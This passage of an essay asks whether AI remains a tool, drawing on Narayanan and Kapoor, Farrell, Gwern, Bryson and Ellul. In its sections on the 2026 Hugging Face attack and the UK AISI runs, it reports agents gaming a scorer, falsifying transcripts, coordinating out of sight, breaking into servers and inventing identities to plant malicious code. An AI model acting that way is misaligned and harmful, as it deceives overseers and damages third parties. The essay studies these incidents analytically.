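The fixed list matters because companies can otherwise choose which results to publish. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions or substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged failures on other major problems. OpenAI had not disclosed the number of failures or how much human guidance the model received. Epoch counted every failure, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes Epoch's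 runs as autonomous.

Lean removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about the ten results. None of the ten had been peer reviewed at the time. For the Erdős problems on Epoch's list, 50 of the Lean statements came from an existing public library, and Bloom reviewed the rest. Epoch links to OpenAI's Lean proofs for problems on the list, so other people can run them through a checker. A mathematician still has to read any proof in the October release that has no Lean version.

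Lean cannot show that a result is new, either. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. As far as anyone knows, that objection doesn't apply to Astra's solutions in Epoch's tests, because Epoch found no earlier solution to any of the 68 problems.

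This is strong evidence that AI can produce ideas. The musical dice games also produced something new, but any throw gave an acceptable minuet, whereas almost any string of symbols fails as a proof. Astra found a counterexample to one of the problems in all six attempts, so luck is a poor explanation. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) had by July already credited AI systems with "significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics". But Bloom chose the problems and Epoch decided how much to spend on them, so the models originated ways to reach an end that people had given them.

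### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet. Instead, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they exchanged messages, got online and obtained some private data by breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had directed them to do so.

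OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spend six days at its offices studying the events of 7 to 13 July. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI used only internally, and the researchers attribute roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

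OpenAI staff had deleted an earlier message board on 6 July while repairing the system that hosted it, without realising what it was. Tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents had found another way to communicate, which is not the kind of thing the software on the Boeing 737 MAX could have done.

Many of the exercises were probably impossible. Of the 898, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out the flags without completing the exercises, but they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check the record for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

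METR used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in learning about the scorer or getting access to it, and 89 in finding solutions or the records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. On both accounts, agents attacked Hugging Face because they expected the attack to help them pass a test.

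An agent's written reasoning may not be what produced its behaviour, and METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though the falsifications METR saw were minor. The agents' actions fit the same explanation, however. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the practice programs. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as one would expect if the attack were only a subgoal. METR adds that this agent's record ended soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

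METR found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) earlier report, in July, that the models might not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. A few agents acted on such concerns. One declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data, which the agent that proposed it then dropped. If the written reasoning is genuine, this comes closer to Dung's standard of endorsing or rejecting a reason than anything a chess program does. Such restraint was rare, and METR found no agent that had tried to alert a human.

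### The UK test runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win over the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

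Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are hard to interpret because most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent, and later agents reused some of what it had left behind. The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. The agents therefore did not have to break out of anything, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also notes.

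AISI concluded that the agent had acted to complete the task it was set. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone or forbidden it to do so. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI could not determine whether or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, it still chose the means itself, but the incident is weaker evidence of whether it would deceive a person it knew to be real.

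### Who sets the priorities

Agents doing AI research at the laboratories have more room to choose their own direction than agents in a test. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI said in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the company, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

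OpenAI supports this with a breakdown of its agents' output, in which high-level planning makes up a minimal share. This measure is crude because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines. Agents could therefore influence many decisions without producing much text about them. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic also expects humans to keep control of the direction of research on its present path, but human review of code has become a bottleneck there. If reviewers cannot keep up, they may still choose a project's goal while knowing less and less about how agents pursue it.

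These are the companies' own accounts, and no outsider has checked them the way METR checked the agents' transcripts. Still, neither company claims that its systems choose what the laboratory works on, even though such a claim would impress investors.

### Whether any agent chose its own end

Harari's second premise is well supported for means and subgoals. No person assigned the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents made the plan themselves, divided up the work, and revised the plan when they ran into obstacles. The premise is harder to judge for final goals, because the agents pursued a goal that was not quite the one they had been given.

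In ExploitGym, each agent was instructed to use one particular flaw in the practice program and told that other approaches would fail. Faking results can never achieve that goal, so an agent that fakes them is pursuing a passing score instead. OpenAI found that attempts at complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training had reinforced them. If this explains the faking, the agents did not choose the goal of passing by any means, and nobody at OpenAI wanted them to have it. Wiener warned about this kind of mismatch in 1960.

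The best evidence that agents acquired new goals is their behaviour towards one another. OpenAI says some of them stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began seeking access and information for what they called the "collective". Some agreed to experiments that could make them fail their own task, so that others could learn from the result. In METR's sample of 100, 21 agents cited helping others as a reason for joining the attack.

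There are less dramatic explanations. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it thinks they began the unauthorised communication by generalising from that training. Agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Many volunteers believed that the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose by helping. One agent that still expected to pass cancelled an experiment because it judged the risk to its own task too great. Researchers could test this more cleanly by giving agents tasks they can certainly complete and seeing whether they sacrifice those tasks for other agents that have no authority over them.

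The experiments also bear on Harari's claim at Davos that AI agents can acquire a will to survive. Some of the agents that volunteered expected the experiment to end their run permanently, but went ahead because the results might help others pass. One was reluctant, but the loss it wrote about was its remaining budget, which an agent needs to do any task.

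## The case that AI remains a tool

Many writers still call AI a tool, even though agents have broken into another company's servers without being told to. Some mean that people can keep AI under control, whatever it can do. Others mean that a language model is a medium through which people use one another's knowledge, as they do with print. A third group thinks developers can choose between building tools and agents, and should build tools. Someone who thinks today's agents really act can reject the second claim and still accept the other two.

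### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the case for human control of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They offer the title phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will determine AI's effects, and that AI is not an agent in determining its own future. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

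Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction on slow adoption. A better model changes the economy only after companies build products on it and other organisations rearrange their work around those products. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely affected productivity statistics, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to take decades too. They cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. That study predates most AI agents, and hours of human use are a poor measure of the work agents do unattended.

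They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic built a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the condition.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In their account, the fear of losing control assumes two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and growing power leads to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, which means getting powerful systems not to act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that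 capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they would rather prevent this from giving AI systems more power. A model may understand finance better than any banker, for example, but it cannot move a bank's money if the bank gives it no access to accounts.

Most of their methods come from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires. A circuit breaker halts a system when it crosses a safety threshold, as the exchange's stop logic did in the Flash Crash. Designers can make actions reversible and use simple, reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones. Someone who sends an agent to book a train could avoid having to trust its judgement about money by giving it a payment card with a £50 limit and telling the card issuer to block payments to anyone but rail companies.

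Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in requiring a person to approve every action. They think that either the person will end up approving actions without scrutiny or the company will lose business to a less careful competitor. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 came close to approving without scrutiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis. That is a large exclusion, since armies are among the institutions most likely to give machines power over life and death.

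Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to commercial competition is regulation, and their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry, while Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after losing its licence. They think safety contributed to these results. They may be right, but a regulator could take Cruise's cars off the road, whereas few regulators have similar power over a company that runs coding agents on its own computers.

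In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor went further, writing that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a proposal by Narayanan, Kapoor and others to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. Suppose two agents each get 90 of 100 bookings right. If one fails only on international trains, a travel firm can give those bookings to a person, but if the other fails unpredictably, the firm has to check all 100.

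### Replies to the normal view

The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the essay "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". One dispute is about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance sets a limit that good forecasters have nearly reached. Alexander argued that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor say he missed their point, which is about people who use AI and other tools. Better AI would improve those people's forecasts too.

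Narayanan and Kapoor's answer works only while the people using AI contribute something. They concede that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. If more work becomes like chess, people using AI will increasingly just accept its advice, and they will be a poor check on it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few such tasks, and they say that their optimism about control depends on AI not being meaningfully more capable than people who have its help.

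The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the economy but not of risk. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they grant that attackers can use AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it, so slow adoption gives little protection against misuse. They rely instead on resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Governments could fund hospitals to find flaws in their software before attackers do, and companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer this to restricting which models companies may release, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

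They also admit that governments have done little of this. They blame the American government's slow procedures and many veto points, which make it easier for a president to act against a few AI companies than for many agencies to work together. This is a problem for the claim that AI remains a tool, because a society doesn't control AI merely by being able to.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. Their guide locates AI's risks in deployment rather than development, which is supposed to give people time to respond. But the attack came during an internal test, mostly from a model that OpenAI had not released. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI secured its test badly and that better access controls would have stopped the agents, which may well be true. Even so, the agents got past the limits around them by searching for gaps, without needing to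 improve their own design, and more capable agents will probably be better at searching.

This also gives some support to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who argues that people cannot treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects. His claim alone does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. To answer them, he must also claim that greater capability weakens the external limits on AI's power.

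Narayanan told an interviewer that he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026, according to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI's coding agents still need frequent help with longer tasks, which suggests this has not quite happened. But most personal errands are shorter than those tasks, so an assistant might meet his standard sooner than a research agent would.

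### A medium and not an actor

Narayanan and Kapoor's view would still hold if AI agents turned out to have goals, provided that people could contain them. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), by contrast, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that it is a basic mistake to think of large models as intelligent agents. The four, who work in political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that other people have gathered.

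Farrell and colleagues compare language models with markets. A price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product, and leaves out nearly all the detail. When the price of flour rises, a baker can use less flour without knowing that a harvest failed. A language model similarly summarises an enormous body of text, and its users can rearrange the summary in new ways. In the researchers' view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers in training. The chatbot seems to be a character because people have always used characters, from Hercules to Peter Rabbit, to pass on information.

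Farrell and colleagues also say that language models lack the abilities of intelligent agents, which perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design new goals. They accept that an artificial system might do all this one day, but deny that making language models larger will produce one. Shalizi (2025), the statistician among them, wrote on his website that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

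Astra's 2026 proofs are hard to describe as retrieval because, as far as anyone knows, nobody had published them before. Astra presumably built them from published methods, and Farrell and colleagues accept that models can reorganise what they have learned. But human mathematicians also build proofs from published methods, so if doing this counts as using a cultural technology, it doesn't distinguish a model from a mathematician.

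Agents also do several things on Farrell and colleagues' list. They get the result of each step and can change their plans. It is still uncertain whether any agent has designed a new goal, as the "collective" at OpenAI shows. The description in *Science* therefore fits a chatbot that drafts a letter much better than it fits an agent that spends a day trying to fool a scorer.

Farrell and Shalizi nevertheless repeated the claim in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a category error to treat large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". Much of their essay is about bureaucracies, which all simplify the world to manage it. Each simplification helps some people and hurts others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades. The owners of grain elevators could mix just enough good grain into poor grain to sell the whole lot at the higher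 grade. Farmers lost money and struggled to explain why the system was unfair. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to cause similar disputes, except that nobody may be able to say what a model has left out.

The Chicago grades had no goals, but farmers could not simply stop using them. Markets and bureaucracies can ruin people without intending to, and Farrell and Shalizi stress that people have long described them as monsters for that reason. If AI belongs with them, it is neither an actor nor, as the instrumental view holds, a neutral means under its users' control.

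The two descriptions may also be compatible. A company is a social technology in Farrell and colleagues' sense because it coordinates many people's knowledge. Courts also treat it as an actor that can sign contracts and break the law. Similarly, an AI agent could be built from people's writing and still choose its next step.

### The Vatican on choosing and deciding

The Catholic Church reaches a similar conclusion from its view of human nature. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that Pope Francis had approved. It describes AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. According to the note, human intelligence belongs to a whole person who has a body, lives among others and seeks the truth, while a machine only performs tasks. The note also holds that only a human being can be a moral agent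 and bear responsibility for what happens.

A thing's origin does not settle whether it acts. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for their work, so sheepdogs are partly a product of human intelligence, but a sheepdog still decides which way to run. The note's argument therefore depends on its account of what a person is. A reader who accepts that account can agree that an AI agent chooses its own steps but still deny that it bears any blame for them.

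Speaking to G7 leaders in June 2024, Pope Francis called AI a tool, but a tool of its own kind. He said that the user of a knife controls it, whereas an AI system can adapt to its task and make choices independently of a person if its designers build it that way. In his account, a machine chooses among possibilities by fixed criteria or statistics, while a human being can also decide, which takes wisdom and a weighing of values. Harari used the same example of a knife at Davos to argue that AI is not a tool. He and Francis seem to agree about what AI does but disagree about whether to call it a tool.

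In a message to a conference on AI and corporate governance in June 2025, Francis's successor, Leo XIV, repeated that AI is above all a tool. He added that tools point back to the intelligence of their makers and take much of their moral character from the intentions of their users. This is closer to the third proposition of the instrumental view than Francis's speech was, because a user's intentions explain little about an action that no user intended.

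### Tool AI as a design choice

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that developers could avoid much of the danger of advanced AI by building tools rather than agents. A tool in his sense calculates which action would best achieve some aim and reports the result to a person, while an agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action, a difference that may be a few lines of code. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it.

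The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied in a 2016 essay, "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", that economic pressure would turn tools into agents. One reason he gives is that agents are faster. Suppose a program takes 1 second to propose a step and a person takes 59 seconds to approve it. Making the program ten times faster cuts the total from 60 seconds to 59.1, but removing the person cuts it to 1. As the program gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay. His other reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to gather and which calculations to run.

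Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a way to get the benefits of advanced AI without a single powerful agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he described a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One might design a bridge, another check the design and a third estimate the bridge's cost. Together the services could do whatever a superintelligent agent could do, including developing better services, but none would pursue a long-term goal in the world. Gwern's argument applies here too, because customers who must coordinate the services themselves will be tempted to pay for an agent to do it.

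Events since then mostly support Gwern. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it only answered questions. In January 2025 OpenAI introduced Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and in February Anthropic introduced Claude Code, which edits and runs software. OpenAI's researchers have since begun using agents heavily. Developers also came to rely heavily on training by reward, which fits Gwern's point about learning.

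He predicted both that tools would turn into agents and why, and the reason is harder to establish. OpenAI and Anthropic may have built agents because customers wanted them, or because the companies wanted to automate their own research. Firms that kept to tools and lost customers as a result would be better evidence. People also still steer many agents, so the shift from tools to agents is less complete than the sales figures for either might suggest.

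Several researchers responded to the spread of agents by renewing the case for tools. In February 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the training methods behind modern AI, and his co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would track their uncertainty. They also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that each action an agent proposes would cause harm, and the software would block the action if the estimate were above a limit such as 1%.

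A guardrail of this kind is useful only if somebody has built an agent for it to guard. The Scientist AI could also become part of an agent. A user could ask it which action would most likely achieve her aim, have ordinary software carry out that action, and ask again with the result. The model's lack of goals would then matter less than who is allowed to build such a loop.

In the same month, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues, all then at Hugging Face, argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that write and run their own code without constraints set by people. They said the risks to people grow as users give up more control. Their proposal allows partly autonomous agents, which makes it easier to adopt than a ban on all agents but harder to enforce. The following year, agents that OpenAI thought it had constrained attacked Hugging Face.

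Keep The Future Human, a campaign essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues for tool AI and calls on governments to prevent the development of uncontrollable general AI. Aguirre claims that tool AI could provide almost everything people want from the technology. If Gwern is right, what tools can't provide is valuable enough that companies will not voluntarily stop at tools, so Aguirre is right that the choice needs government backing.

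All these proposals imply that AI does not have to be a tool, since Karnofsky and Bengio would have had no reason to recommend tools if agents were impossible. Their argument is about what developers should build, so it is consistent with Harari's claim that developers have already built some AI agents.

### Calling AI an actor and who answers for it

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects to calling AI an actor because treating a machine as responsible for what it does can shift blame away from its makers and owners. In a 2010 essay with the deliberately provocative title "Robots Should Be Slaves", she argued that people own robots and determine their goals, either directly or by deciding how the robots acquire their intelligence. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Bryson and two legal scholars,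 Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, warned that companies could use such a status to shield themselves from liability, since a court would have no effective way to penalize a robot without money or feelings.

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, it argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called a remarkable submission. In February 2024, it ordered the airline to pay.

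Bryson's argument is partly about how we should describe AI. If calling AI an actor helps companies escape blame, that is a reason to be careful with the word, but it isn't evidence that AI does not act.

Her premise that people determine a robot's goals is a claim about what AI is, and it is as ambiguous as Samuel's remark about what people put into a program. OpenAI's agents seem to have learned in training to pursue a passing score, so the premise is probably true of them if "determine" means "cause", but it is false if "determine" means "choose".

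However, responsibility does not depend on which is meant. Employers often have to pay for harm that their employees do at work, even though employees are clearly actors. Dog owners can be liable for bites they did nothing to encourage. The law could therefore recognise that an AI agent chose an action and still hold its developer or user liable. European law already puts some duties on developers. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the act obliges providers of AI models to report certain incidents, but warns that a narrow reading of the act could leave events like the Hugging Face attack unreported.

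## Ellul and his contemporaries on technology that follows its own course

Most people who call AI a tool assume that people controlled earlier tools. Ellul (1964), in *The Technological Society*, denied this and called it vanity to pretend that anyone could check or guide the technical world taking shape around him. Ellul was a historian of law and institutions at the University of Bordeaux, whose book first appeared in French in 1954. He had read Marx as a student during the Depression, and Marx remained the main influence on his sociology, but Ellul came to think that Marx's focus on capital was out of date. In *Perspectives on Our Age*, he recalls starting from the simple idea that a Soviet factory and an American one were exactly the same. If a revolution in ownership leaves the factory unchanged, something other than ownership must explain what happens there.

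Ellul's explanation is technique, a term he used for much more than machines. *Confronting the Technological Society*, a retrospective on the book in The New Atlantis, quotes his definition of technique as all "methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. A filing system, an advertising campaign and a runner's training plan can all be techniques in this sense. Some English translations render the French word as "technology", as *Ellul and Technique* notes, and this makes readers think only of machines.

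### Before and after the Industrial Revolution

People have always had techniques in the looser sense of regular methods of getting a result, such as striking a flint to make a spark. *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) explains how Ellul distinguished traditional techniques from modern ones. People used traditional techniques in only a few areas of life and left the rest to custom and private initiative. They made do with the methods they had and rarely learned new ones from distant groups. A community could therefore fit its techniques into a way of life it valued for other reasons.

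People once wanted more from a tool than efficiency. Ellul writes that the craftsman who carved a Toledo sword blade cared about beauty for its own sake. Even in the nineteenth century, manufacturers decorated sewing machines with cast-iron flowers and engraved bulls' heads on the first tractors. They gave up these ornaments because they were wasteful and could throw a wheel out of balance. Ellul thought modern talk of liberty and justice was a similar ornament, which people discard once it interferes too much with technical progress.

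Ellul explained the change by five conditions that coincided around 1800: centuries of accumulated experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society flexible enough to give up its old customs, and a clear intention to exploit technical possibilities. He admitted that he could not say why inventions had suddenly multiplied in the late eighteenth century. Most of these conditions concern people and their institutions, so by his own account society once determined how technique developed, and he had to show that it no longer does.

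### The characteristics of modern technique

Ellul's case rests on six characteristics of modern technique. He also lists rationality and artificiality, but sets them aside as already well known.

Ellul calls one characteristic the automatism of technical choice. Suppose a factory manager learns that a new furnace melts the same amount of steel with a fifth less coal. In Ellul's view, the manager has nothing left to decide, because the measurements already determine which furnace to use. Heystee compares this to working out whether 4 is greater than 3.

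Ellul used the term "self-augmentation" to mean that techniques multiply because each one creates problems that people solve with further techniques. *Technique and Control*, a guide to his work, gives the example of cars, whose side effects prompted more inventions to deal with them. Ellul thought this growth hardly depends on any particular person, since one discovery follows almost necessarily from the last. He accepted that some fields stall for a time.

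Ellul's term for the unity of technique is *unicité*, which his translator rendered as "monism". It means that people cannot keep the parts of technique they like and reject the rest. Ellul's example was nuclear research, which he thought had to produce the atomic bomb before it could supply power to industry. He also held that a method already includes its use. In his view, a man who runs over his neighbour is no longer practising the technique of driving, so he has not put that technique to an evil use. Ellul therefore rejected the instrumental view's claim that technology is neutral.

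The necessary linking of techniques means that one technique brings others into existence. More productive machines required new commercial methods to sell what they made. Factories also drew people into cities, which then needed town planning, and mass entertainment to make city life bearable. Nobody had to plan the whole sequence, because each step answered a need that the previous one had created.

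Ellul argues that technique is universal, both across the world and across the different parts of life. The matching Soviet and American factories illustrate its geographical spread, as do the ports and railways that shipping companies use everywhere. Within a society, even a poet who writes by hand relies on printing, finance and telecommunications to reach readers.

Ellul thought that autonomy followed from the other characteristics, and he made a practical claim and a moral one about it. The practical claim is that politics and economics follow technical change rather than steer it. Ellul argued, for example, that armies and factories adopted automation because it had become possible, and that the military and economic reasons came afterwards. The moral claim is that people judge technical decisions only by technical standards. The New Atlantis illustrates Ellul's thinking with standardised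 tests in American schools. Once the tests are in place, everyone involved works on raising scores and loses sight of what education is for.

Ellul attributed autonomy to the technical system as a whole. He accepted that people operate machines, build roads and print newspapers, but thought that they gradually adapt their lives to these activities. In his last chapter, he discussed "thinking machines" and quoted a description of an automatic pilot that uses its own errors to stay on course. He granted that such machines belonged to a very different category from earlier techniques. Some technicians hoped these machines would help people master their technical surroundings, but he replied that they were only "techniques of the second degree". On his view, a machine that selects its own actions can be new without changing who is in control, because people had already lost control.

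### From the most efficient method to the end of choice

Ellul's argument for this conclusion is spread over several chapters, but it can be put in five steps:

1. For any technical task, calculation shows which method is most efficient.
2. People adopt that method because it works, and those who refuse do worse than those who accept.
3. Each method creates needs that only further methods can meet, and the methods depend on one another, so people cannot give up one without giving up the rest.
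4. Techniques now cover every part of life.
5. Calculations of efficiency therefore settle what happens in every part of life, and people no longer choose.

As Heystee explains it, work counts as technical in Ellul's sense only to the extent that the person doing it makes no meaningful choice. Technical choices are therefore automatic by definition, but the claim that such decisions have crowded out all others could be false.

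### Efficient at what

A method is efficient only relative to a result that somebody wants and costs that somebody counts. Suppose a town council wants the most efficient way to get people to work. A car journey costs £8 and takes half an hour, while a bus journey costs £4 and takes an hour. The council's engineers calculate the full cost of a journey as

*c* = *f* + *vt*

where *f* is the money spent, *t* is the time in hours and *v* is the value of an hour. If an hour is worth £4, the car costs £10 and the bus £8, so the bus is more efficient. If an hour is worth £12, the car costs £14 and the bus £16, so the car is more efficient. The calculation is as automatic as Ellul says, but only after someone has chosen *v*. Someone also decided to leave out exhaust fumes, and the fact that children can take a bus but can't drive.

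Ellul anticipated part of this objection. He observed that technicians who noticed society had lost sight of its goals would treat the loss as another technical problem. They would measure human needs, calculate goals from the measurements, and leave out whatever they could not express in numbers. In the bus example, the council could ask commuters how much they would pay to save an hour and use the average as *v*.

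But a survey doesn't remove the choice either, because somebody has to decide that willingness to pay is the right measure, even though it gives more weight to people with more money. Ellul is more convincing on whether anyone notices the choice. If the engineers present *v* as a fact and the councillors accept it, the town has made a political decision without debating it. That is a serious loss, but the councillors could undo it by asking where the number came from.

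Competition gives Ellul's argument firmer support. An army that uses a less efficient weapon may lose the war, and a firm with higher costs may go bankrupt, so their rivals impose the standard of efficiency on them, whatever their leaders would prefer. However, rivalry between states and firms is political and economic, and Ellul claimed that politics and economics no longer determine technical progress.

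The history of computers also counts against that claim. *Technique and Control* says that Ellul tends to downplay the role of governments and businesses in innovation. It points out that the American military funded ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to calculate the paths of artillery shells, and later paid for the network that grew into the internet. Ellul could answer that armies wanted better calculations only because war had already become technical. But if a government's need for a weapon counts as a technical cause, hardly any cause could count as political.

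Ellul's example of nuclear research is easier to check. Physicists ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before anyone tested a bomb, though they built it as part of the bomb project. Canada and Japan have since run nuclear power stations without making a bomb. They learned a good deal from countries that had made one, so Ellul may be right that the world as a whole was unlikely to get nuclear power without the bomb. But a single country can accept one part of a technique and refuse another, which he seemed to deny.

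### Whether technique is a being

*The Technological Society* describes technique as something that tolerates no judgement, requires predictability and creates a new morality. Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and professor of English, complained about this kind of description at a 1962 conference in Santa Barbara that discussed an essay by Ellul. Ong agreed with much of the essay but said that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, thought that Ellul's idea of technique was too broad.

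Ellul's interpreters disagree about how to take this language. Heystee argues that Ellul did not literally believe technique exists apart from the people and machines that carry it out. Where Ellul writes that technique does something, Heystee tries to describe people performing technical operations. Nordenhaug (2024), in *Technological Agency and Dialectical Freedom*, thinks this kind of translation misses Ellul's point. On this reading, Ellul deliberately wrote "it" where modern people talking about making history would say "we", because he thought no such "we" was in charge.

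Heystee's version is easier to test, but it weakens Ellul's claim. "Technique requires larger factories" becomes something like "managers build larger factories because they expect lower costs", and a tax or a strike would sometimes have changed the managers' minds. Nordenhaug's version keeps the claim as sweeping as Ellul made it, but Nordenhaug concedes that the totality Ellul described cannot be verified empirically.

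### What would refute Ellul

If a town bans cars from its centre, people seem to have chosen to give up an efficient technique. A follower of Ellul could reply that town planning is itself a technique and that the planners found a more efficient use for the streets. Keeping the cars would have confirmed the thesis too. Ellul's account also allows other answers to apparent counterexamples. Customs that survive can be remnants that technique has yet to replace, fields that stop advancing can be exceptions, and bad uses of a machine don't count as technique.

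Ellul's thesis would be testable if its supporters fixed the measure of efficiency in advance. They could predict, for example, that rich countries with the same technical means will come to use them in the same way. The prediction would be false if two such countries organised their transport or hospitals very differently for generations because their voters wanted different things. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) later reworked the thesis around processes that people can look for in particular cases.

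In a foreword to the American edition, Ellul named three things that would prove his forecast wrong: a general war, an intervention by God, or a growing number of people who recognise the threat to their freedom and decide to change course. The last is hard to reconcile with his remark that it is vanity to think anyone can guide the technical world. It also makes his thesis much weaker, because if enough people could change course by deciding to, technology is out of control only in the sense that not enough people have tried.

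### Ellul's later statement and his defenders

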